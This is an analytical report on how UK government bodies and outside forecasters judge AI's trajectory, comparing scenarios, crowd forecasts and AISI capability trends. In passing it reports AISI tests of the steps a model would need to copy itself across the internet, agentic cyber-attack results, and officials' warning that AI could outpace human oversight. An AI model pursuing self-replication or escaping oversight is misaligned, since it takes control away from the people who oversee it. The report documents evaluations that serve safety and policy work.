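Another defence of omitting probabilities is that a low number may lead people to stop thinking about a scenario. If GO-Science gave Take-Off a 10 per cent chance, some departments would probably skip it, even though a 10 per cent chance of losing control of critical systems would be among the gravest risks facing the country. This danger is real, but leaving the number out doesn't remove it, because a reader who privately puts the chance at 1 per cent has even less reason to prepare.

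### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project, thinks governments can use both scenarios and probabilities. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed that planners describe plausible futures and that forecasters judge how likely each one is, reporting regularly on which seems to be emerging. Tetlock's forecasting company, Good Judgment, profits from confidence in forecasts. Its summary, also titled *A Better Crystal Ball*, ends by inviting readers to book a consultation.

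Peter Scoblic, Tetlock's co-author, has criticised both modellers and scenario planners. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview, he said modellers went wrong in the 1950s, when they came to believe that they could know the future if they modelled it carefully enough. He said some scenario planners make the opposite mistake and talk as if reality placed no constraints on the future. GO-Science mostly avoids that mistake, since its consistency checks are meant to remove scenarios that contradict themselves. But *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes planners who will discuss plausibility but never probability, and GO-Science treats its five scenarios the same way.

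Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman turned the idea into a procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a paper for Metaculus and the American research organisation RAND. Planners first write scenarios in the usual way. They identify the forces behind each one, then the signals (observable events) that would show those forces at work. They turn the best signals into questions for a crowd to forecast, giving priority to those whose answers would be most informative to decision-makers. They revise the scenarios as the forecasts change. One of the tools for choosing questions is adapted from a figure in GO-Science's own guide to foresight.

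The gap between downloadable and commercial models would be a good signal of which British scenario is unfolding. The Government Office for Science estimated the gap at about three months in its 2026 report. It narrows in the Open Frontier scenario and widens to 18 months in Transformation Economy, so a crowd of forecasters could predict whether it will exceed a year at the end of 2028.

Suppose an official considers those two worlds equally likely, and thinks a gap of more than a year has a 10 per cent chance in Open Frontier and an 80 per cent chance in Transformation Economy (all these figures are invented). If the gap exceeds a year, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of Transformation Economy; otherwise, they become 4.5 to 1 in favour of Open Frontier. The official would learn this a year before the start of 2030, with some time left to change a policy on competition or jobs, and would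 get an earlier warning from the crowd's forecast.

Forecasts of this kind are worth making precise. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, found that rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into broad categories, like those behind phrases such as "likely", made them less accurate. But tournament questions have clear answers and mostly close within about a year. The result supports putting numbers on signals, but it is much weaker evidence for putting a probability on a whole scenario several years away.

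The combined method takes work, because somebody must write dozens of questions, keep a crowd of forecasters interested in them and judge what each answer implies for the larger story. Even if the crowd is right about every signal, the planners can still misjudge what the signals mean. The UK government once had its own forecasting crowd, Cosmic Bazaar, but the published accounts of the scenarios describe no attempt to use it.

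### Does the range still cover the forecasts?

GO-Science published its second set of scenarios in June 2026. Take-Off is the scenario with the fastest progress of the five, with AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Five months after publication, some forecasters thought something very similar could happen sooner.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The range reflects differences between the writers, who all belong to the AI Futures Project. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times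 as fast.

They had not expected this when they made their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They were right to change the forecast after such a surprise, but the surprise is also a reason to doubt the new version of the model. They said that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

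Sentinel, another forecasting group, also expects an early date. It moved its estimate for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

A larger panel had given much later dates in the spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century, which both groups gave an 80 per cent chance. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying the two percentages gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, and the chance by 2030 must be lower.

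| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | From 2029, with no probability |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

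Different definitions explain some of the gap. For the panel, AGI had to be a product on sale that cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. It had to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, and more than half the panel had to agree that it existed. Lifland and colleagues set a higher standard of skill, requiring AI to beat the very best people, but they did not need a panel to agree. A laboratory could reach their milestone with an expensive, unreleased system while the panel's remained unmet for years.

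However, definitions can hardly explain a difference of two decades. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before METR's estimate, and it appears to have been too cautious about the near term. Its median expert expected AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours, at an 80 per cent success rate, by the end of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

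If the panel is right, Take-Off will not happen by 2030, and ministers should give most of their attention to the other four scenarios. But if Lifland and colleagues are right, the AI in Take-Off may arrive more than a year earlier than the scenario assumes. By 2030 the world would then have lived with such AI for over two years, and the AI would probably have improved a great deal further, which none of the five scenarios describes. A department that planned to have its safeguards ready for 2029 would not have them when it needed them most.

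GO-Science could address this without endorsing anyone's odds by adding a version of Take-Off that starts in 2027. Its scenarios are meant to stretch policymakers' thinking, so they should include a future that some forecasters consider about as likely as not. GO-Science could add a note that other experts expect something similar two decades later.

AI progress, most visibly in mathematics, has also cast doubt on the bottom of the range. At the lowest capability score, AI in 2030 supports scientific advances but can't drive breakthroughs on its own, and remains poor at producing new insights. The Government Office for Science names software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as fields where this AI beats experts. It includes mathematics among such fields only in the middle trajectory, where progress continues until 2030.

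AI reached much of that standard in 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. After that proof, it is hard to describe AI as poor at producing new insights, at least in mathematics.

These results do not rule out the rest of the slow trajectory. Nobody can check a negotiation or a long-term strategy step by step, as mathematicians can check a proof, and GO-Science expects skilled people to keep their lead in such work if progress slows. AI could also stop improving at those tasks tomorrow. OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) treats a stall in progress as plausible, though GO-Science's scenarios leave it out. But even if AI stalled now, its mathematical ability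 would already be above the minimum that GO-Science set for 2030. Officials who test a policy against Slow Burn should therefore raise the scenario's level of mathematical ability to what AI can already do, but keep its assumptions of a cautious public and slow-moving employers.

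## Which independent forecasters have advised the government on AI?

Outside groups' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by about two decades. Government bodies have paid two of these groups, Rethink Priorities and Epoch AI, for work on where AI is heading. Both are research organisations, and neither runs a forecasting platform or a panel of superforecasters. There is less public evidence that the groups best known for forecasting have advised the government, and for some there is none.

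| Organisation | Strongest public evidence of contact on AI |
|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | A government contract for AI forecasting, 2024 |
| Epoch AI | A study paid for by AISI, 2024 |
| Metaculus | GO-Science cited one of its questions, 2023 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | A briefing paper aimed at the government, 2023 |
| Swift Centre | Its director's own statement |
| Samotsvety, Sentinel, Good Judgment, Forecasting Research Institute | None found |

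INFER, which shared questions with PHIA in 2023, is not in the table because it was a US government project.

### The work officials paid for

DSIT awarded its 2024 forecasting contract to Rethink Priorities without a competition. The initial price was £44,134, and DSIT later extended the work and raised the fee by half. The contract notice does not include any forecasting questions or probabilities, or identify the intended readers.

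A much larger contract followed in July 2025. AISI would pay Rethink Priorities UK up to £5 million for research and for tests of AI's cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Eighteen organisations had bid. The notice describes AISI's mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Forecasts could help with that, but the notice doesn't mention forecasting, so the contract is stronger evidence that officials trusted Rethink Priorities than that they wanted forecasts from it.

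Epoch AI's paid work is easier to assess because the results are public. AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* confirms that AISI funded Epoch to find out why researchers disagree about when AI will automate their jobs. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, two expected only modest help from better coding assistants, and four were in between. Most stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions.

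One of the eight called a 20 to 50 per cent gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. Just over two years later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That estimate is uncertain, and it measures a company's rate of progress rather than one researcher's productivity. But if it is even roughly right, the pessimists were too cautious, and more than half of the five years is still to come.

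The eight did agree that engineering tasks such as coding and debugging would drive any automation in that period. This was probably more useful to AISI than an average of their dates, because the institute could use it to decide which skills to test.

### Citations, people and claims

In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) credits 13 references to Epoch AI, on subjects such as AI companies' revenue, data centres and the cost of training models. The full list includes no forecasting platform or panel of superforecasters, although GO-Science cited Metaculus in 2023. Officials therefore used Epoch mainly for measurements and trends, which fits their decision not to estimate likelihoods. The references show that someone in government read Epoch's work, but not that Epoch briefed anyone.

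The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, wrote more directly for the government. In August 2023, as officials were preparing for the Bletchley summit, it published a briefing paper with the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) judged that Britain was "inadequately resilient" to AI risks and wanted to shape how the government understood and responded to them. They aimed to give officials a framework for policy rather than probabilities.

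The Swift Centre, which sells the work of a team of forecasters, has the closest personal link to Whitehall. Its executive director used to work at the Treasury and was head of strategy at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on AI. The director also claims to have led projects with the British government, without naming the subject or the department. Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies* describes work for Google DeepMind, an aerospace company and a nuclear-risk organisation, but none for the government. The claim may well be true, since clients often want confidentiality, but it is too vague to show that any of the projects concerned AI policy.

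Samotsvety, its successor Sentinel, Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute do not appear in the contracts above or among the 2026 references. They could still have briefed officials privately or given evidence to Parliament, but none of the documented contacts comes with the question, probability, date and audience needed to check a briefing on AI.

Outside AI, the environment department (Defra) awarded a £49,500 contract, *CSD19 Integrative Foresight and Forecasting*, to combine the two methods in judging biological threats to animals, plants and fungi. Defra also wanted to set thresholds for early action and test how its decision-makers would respond when a threat crossed one. This approach is close to what Scoblic and Tetlock recommended.

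### From individual estimates to advice

The Swift Centre produced forecasts for Google DeepMind, which had designed a set of tests of AI capabilities. DeepMind wanted to know how future models would perform on the tests, and whether those capabilities would make AI a more important global issue. The centre chose forecasters with experience of AI. DeepMind's staff could read the forecasters' analysis on the centre's platform and question them as they worked. DeepMind included the final forecasts in a published paper.

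In its second question, DeepMind asked for a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. Owen did something similar in his interviews. He asked the researchers to suppose that AI could take an existing model, replace one of its main components with a more efficient version, retrain it and measure the result. One said this would automate 60 per cent of their time. Another said it would save hours or days in a project lasting months. Six of the eight thought that AI able to do tasks like this would automate a substantial share of researchers' hours, but six also doubted that it would be able to do them soon. Asking the two questions separately showed that most of the disagreement was about timing.

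Both examples are conditional on what AI can do. Ministers more often need to know how a policy would change the odds. Suppose forecasters give a 10 per cent chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack if the government does nothing, and 6 per cent if it makes DNA suppliers screen their customers (these figures and those below are invented). The policy would reduce the risk by four percentage points. If an attack would cost £50 billion, screening is worth up to £2 billion.

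This calculation can go badly wrong if the government would act only after bad news. For example, it might pass the law only if tests showed that AI had become much more dangerous. The chance of an attack would then be 30 per cent without the law and 15 per cent with it. If the tests were reassuring, there would be no law and the chance would be 5 per cent. Accurate forecasters would therefore put the chance of an attack at 15 per cent if the law passes and 5 per cent if it doesn't. A hurried reader would conclude that the law triples the risk, when it actually halves it. Officials can avoid this mistake by asking for both probabilities assuming the same test results.

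Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. The government either passes the law or doesn't, so only one of the two probabilities can be checked against what happens.

In 2026 the Swift Centre ran a competition to turn forecasts into ministerial advice. Its team forecast five subjects over the next 18 to 24 months: the autonomy of AI agents, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible AI bubble, autonomous weapons and biological threats. Entrants chose one subject and wrote advice addressed to the relevant secretary of state. They set out up to three options, with the risks and costs of each, and recommended one. The template followed the usual British format for such advice. The competition drew 29 entries, and the Swift Centre planned to help get the best to decision-makers.

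The centre's director argues that every policy rests on two predictions, one about what is likely to happen and one about how much the policy would change that, and that most reports state neither. The director also advises outsiders to skip the long report and give officials finished advice or even a draft law, because an official may have only 15 minutes to read a brief. This would make forecasts easier to use, but it would also let the same people control both the probability and the recommendation, and someone who wants a particular law has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The director was previously head of policy at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. Officials could guard against exaggeration by getting the forecast from one group and the policy options from another.

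### How well have outside forecasters done on AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those were about AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and specialists each assigned to what happened.

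| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse. The same improvements in language models produced all four results, so the forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

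The specialists' better results on AI do not prove that they understood it better. Specialists may simply be optimistic about their own fields, and optimism happened to be more accurate for AI. In climate technology, it made specialists less accurate than superforecasters. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

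Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat the formula. This gives some support to GO-Science's preference for Epoch's trend data over crowds, but the formula did well partly by predicting things that, unlike AI, change slowly.

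The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk. Officials therefore could not use the accuracy scores to decide whose warnings about extinction to believe.

The second test used a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI published the results in a review written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

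| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
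| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five test score forecasts were almost exactly right, which is impressive given how far the scores moved. The least accurate forecast was for revenue, which respondents underestimated. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected a stronger public reaction to AI, but public concern barely rose.

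The forecasters underestimated AI's hacking scores by 20 points. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They gave a 60 per cent chance that it would raise its cybersecurity rating and a 65 per cent chance that it would raise its autonomy rating, and it raised both. On the scale INFER uses, the average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.515, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are too few to judge skill. Still, British officials who relied on this group would have had a good idea of AI's progress in mathematics but been less prepared for its progress in hacking and biology.

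The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its account on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Those who expected such machines later did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them sooner. A year of accurate forecasts about test scores is therefore weak evidence of who is right about when such machines will arrive.

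### How independent are the groups of one another?

Agreement among forecasters should make officials more confident only if the forecasters reached their conclusions separately. When Epoch launched, it announced that it worked closely with Rethink Priorities and with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, where Tom Davidson was its adviser. Three parts of the British government later drew on the work of these collaborators: DSIT hired Rethink Priorities, AISI paid Epoch, and GO-Science cited Davidson's model of AI progress in 2023.

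The groups also assess one another. Members of the AI Futures Project, who have published some of the earliest predicted dates for advanced AI, helped to write the review of the 2025 survey, which tracked progress towards the kind of future they expect. The collaboration is unlikely to have distorted the review's scores, because anyone can check them against published results. It could more easily have affected the choice of questions, about half of which concerned tests related to automating AI research.

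The groups have worked together but still disagree. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar compared the assumptions in one of Epoch's models with forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Epoch assumed that spending on training the largest models would grow by 34 to 91 per cent a year, while the superforecasters expected 6 to 11 per cent. Over five years, spending would more than quadruple at Epoch's lowest rate but rise by about two thirds at the superforecasters' highest. The superforecasters also expected spending of $35 million in 2024, less than the $60 million that Epoch estimated for 2023.

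Epoch's assumption looks much closer to what happened. The Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, or grew by over 41 per cent a year. That figure covers much more than training, so it is only a rough check. Still, it shows why it is useful for officials to ask each group for the assumptions behind its date. They can compare a growth rate with company accounts within a year, long before anyone can check a forecast for 2040.

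## How does the AI Security Institute judge where AI is heading?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models itself, sometimes before companies release them, whereas outside forecasters work mostly from published results. It judges where AI is heading mainly by comparing each new model with earlier ones. It also interviews experts about what still limits AI, and studies how far companies use AI to build their next models. This work has produced growth rates and one extrapolation to 2030, without probabilities. The interviews AISI paid Epoch AI to conduct produced a range of opinions rather than a forecast.

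### Testing one model after another

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 systems. Some of its tests are questions that software can mark. In others, a model has to write instructions for a laboratory procedure, attack a simulated computer network or work as an agent that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. AISI also runs trials with people. In one, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

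AISI usually tested each model ten times on each task. It then plotted the best score any model had reached by each release date.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Cyber tasks suited to someone early in a security career | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than experts with PhDs (2022) | Up to 60% better than the experts |
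| Simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% for two models |

These scores are closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, because AISI does not always give a model the best possible tools. Its engineers once spent two weeks improving a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps, and the same model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

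In a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK government officials said the results put "hard numbers" behind a discussion often driven by speculation. Outsiders can't check many of those numbers because AISI doesn't say which model earned which score and withholds the details of its most dangerous tests. That is sensible for security, but readers have to take more on trust than they do with METR, which names the models it measures.

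AISI told readers not to treat the report as a forecast, but said it was "plausible" that the trend would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in the coming years". "Plausible" is not a term on the intelligence profession's probability yardstick, and "the coming years" could mean three years or fifteen, so a minister can learn little from the statement about how urgently to prepare.

### How fast are AI's hacking skills growing?

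AISI planned to publish regular editions of the report, and in 2026 it issued updates on particular subjects. The most important was *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. AISI starts with a set of self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and works out how long each would take a human expert. It has timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

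Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer. AISI uses this to estimate a model's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task it would complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the leading models. If the horizon is *h* now and doubles every *d* months, it will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

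In November 2025 AISI estimated that *d* was 8 months. The Trends Report gave that figure as an upper bound, meaning that progress was at least that fast. By February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months.

| Measurement | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks (November 2025) | Since 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks (February 2026) | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
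| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

AISI's two estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods. The later estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a similar acceleration since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Because Lyptus used different tasks, AISI's choice of tasks is unlikely to have produced the acceleration.

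AISI then found that two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded its trend. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after it released Sonnet 4.5. Even with a doubling time of 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes would have grown to only about 40 minutes in that time. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt. This comparison probably exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its day. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

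Better tests would help to settle this, because tasks of up to 12 hours can't measure the horizon of a model that succeeds at all of them. AISI could calculate horizons only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, success rates were too high.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in stages. In December 2025 it reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It had also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in three of ten. The December finding was therefore out of date within five months, too soon for officials to rely on it for a year's planning. However, the networks were small and undefended,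 and the model began with access to them, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

### The warning to British businesses

On 15 April 2026, before AISI published its new estimate of the doubling time, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. In the same open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they told firms to expect capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year and to plan for it.

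Four months is a little shorter than AISI's February estimate of 4.7. The difference matters fairly little, since four months implies eightfold growth in a year and 4.7 months implies nearly sixfold. The ministers may have rounded down, or used newer data that included Mythos Preview, which would have shortened the estimate.

Kendall and Jarvis also described "frontier model capabilities" in general as doubling, whereas AISI had measured the length of certain cyber tasks that models could complete. A business leader could have concluded that AI would be eight times as good at everything within a year, or that attacks would do eight times as much damage. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and AISI had not measured damage.

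The letter also used a past trend to guide planning, although AISI's researchers describe their curve as "not a future prediction". This was reasonable because the advice did not depend on the exact rate. Kendall and Jarvis asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get a basic security certificate and sign up for free warnings of attacks. Those steps would have been worth taking even with a doubling time of eight months, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn made them look more worthwhile. The difference between four months and eight would matter more to a government deciding how many billions to spend on replacing old computer systems.

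### Why METR's data give both three months and seven

The choice of data can matter even more than it did for AISI's cyber estimates. In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science cited METR figures of 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which imply about seven and a half doublings, or one every 3.1 months.

Yet in October 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* cited METR's work for a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have doubled only 3.3 times between March 2024 and February 2026, reaching about 40 minutes instead of 12 hours.

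METR calculated the seven-month doubling time from models released between 2019 and early 2025, so most of the data predates reasoning models. AISI later fitted a curve to METR's results at 80 per cent reliability, from the first reasoning model onwards, and got 4.2 months. The two figures in the scenarios report also cover recent progress, but a doubling time calculated from two points is more sensitive to each result than one from a curve fitted to every leading model. If the last model had managed 6 hours instead of 12, the doubling time would have been 3.5 months.

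The rates lead to very different plans. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes a 40-hour working week and a 160-hour working month.

| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2027 | Month-long tasks arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months | About 180 hours, or four and a half weeks | Early 2027 |
| 4.2 months | About 87 hours, or just over two weeks | Mid-2027 |
| 7 months | About 39 hours, or one week | Spring 2028 |

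The AI Security Institute had extrapolated from the seven-month figure itself, in the nearest thing to a numerical forecast in its published work. It said that the trend would produce models able to complete month-long software tasks, with 50 per cent reliability, by 2030. Four months later METR's measurements had reached 12 hours, and from there even the slowest of the three rates leads to month-long tasks in 2028. AISI's statement could still come true, because "by 2030" includes any earlier date, but a department that took 2030 as the expected date would have allowed itself too much time.

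The seven-month figure was reasonable, because measuring over a longer period reduces the risk of mistaking a brief spurt for a lasting change, and in 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster rate would continue. An official who wants a single number should probably use one close to 4.2 months, because it covers the current kind of model and is based on more than two results. Testing a plan against all three rates would be better still, since a plan that works only at seven months depends on a slowdown.

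### What AI still could not do in 2025

AISI also asked which limitations stood between current models and AI able to automate most cognitive work. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, an October 2025 AISI study by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, drew on published research, interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, and a workshop with its research staff. Its public summary describes the limitations under six headings. The study also identified eight indicators of progress and the evidence that would show movement on each. AISI files it under "Strategic Awareness", apparently its name for work on where AI is heading.

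| Limitation | Position in 2025 | Evidence that would show progress |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | Models did best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where right answers are easy to recognise | Wins in contests that people judge, such as essay prizes |
| Long tasks | People were better at tasks of more than a few hours | Longer time horizons, including outside software |
| Messy surroundings | A Claude model put in charge of a vending machine made no profit | Better results in field tests |
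| Reliability | Models stated false information with confidence | Fewer errors in long chains of reasoning |
| Adaptability | Models did not keep learning on the job | Models that update themselves in real use, not just in a laboratory |
| Original insight | AI-written papers mostly recycled existing ideas | Papers accepted by leading journals |

This list is more useful than the one GO-Science drew up in 2023 because it gives officials clear-cut evidence to look for, such as an AI winning an essay prize. But Heitmann and colleagues did not give dates by which to expect that evidence.

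Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Four months after AISI described people as better at tasks of more than a few hours, METR reported a 12-hour result, although its measure allows a model to fail half the time. Most of the experts AISI interviewed had called AI's lack of original insight a major shortcoming, but the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that AI had largely overcome it, at least in mathematics.

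AISI mostly chose to interview experts who believe that building larger versions of today's models will be enough to reach AGI, and it warned that the study did not cover the full range of opinion. This was a sensible way to find out what might happen soon, but it makes the study a poor guide to the chance that progress will stall, because AISI heard less from the people most likely to expect a stall.

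### When AI helps to build AI

A steady trend could accelerate if AI takes over the work of improving AI. The Trends Report included simplified AI research tasks, and AISI explained the wider process in its *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026. AI agents at the leading companies now write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce better AI. AISI said that the extent and speed of this process are uncertain, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

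Tests of finished models can't show how much of an AI company's internal work is done by AI. The institute's directors therefore used the companies' own figures in their letter to the Prime Minister, dated the day before the primer appeared. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, each researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day they worked themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), a German blog post about the letter.

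These figures measure activity, and a company's agents could do twelve times as much work without its models improving twelve times as fast. The directors also cited METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is closer to what a minister needs to know. If a doubling time fell from 4.2 months to 2.1, growth over a year would rise from about 7-fold to about 52-fold.

AISI depends on the companies' cooperation for this kind of evidence. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that when MPs questioned the Prime Minister about the letter, one complained that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. AISI can repeat a hacking test on any new model it can access, but it can't continue a series of internal company figures if the company stops supplying them.

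de Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI "could" advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and said that they remained "highly uncertain". That tells the Prime Minister that two well-informed officials are worried. It does not tell him whether they put the chance at 10 per cent or 60, and those figures might justify very different laws.

### The International AI Safety Report

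AISI also supplies part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a broader account of the evidence that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, who commented on the government's main paper for the summit, chairs the report. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed eight secretariat staff from AISI and five from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

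The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, asked whether companies could overcome the limits of their models by making them larger and combining existing methods. It stressed how uneven the models' abilities were. AI already beat people on some tests, but some scientists argued that it still lacked deep conceptual understanding.

The 2026 edition looks further ahead. Bengio's team considered it plausible that by 2030 progress would slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. The team drew on the OECD's scenarios, which are similar but treat a stall separately from a slowdown. The report has to satisfy experts and governments with very different views, and almost all of them can agree that these paths are plausible. But like GO-Science's scenarios, this doesn't tell the minister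 which paths are more likely.

The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on capability. The 2026 report said malicious use of AI "remains difficult to assess" because there was too little systematic data on how common and how serious it was, according to Computer Weekly. AISI can therefore show ministers a trend in models' test performance, but nobody can chart criminal use of the models equally well.

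### Should officials prefer trends to probabilities?

Measurements have a clear advantage over the opinions GO-Science collected in 2023, which put AGI anywhere from 2025 to never, because a time horizon does not depend on which experts attend a workshop. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a formula that extended current trends also did at least as well as individual superforecasters and specialists, and both groups greatly underestimated AI progress.

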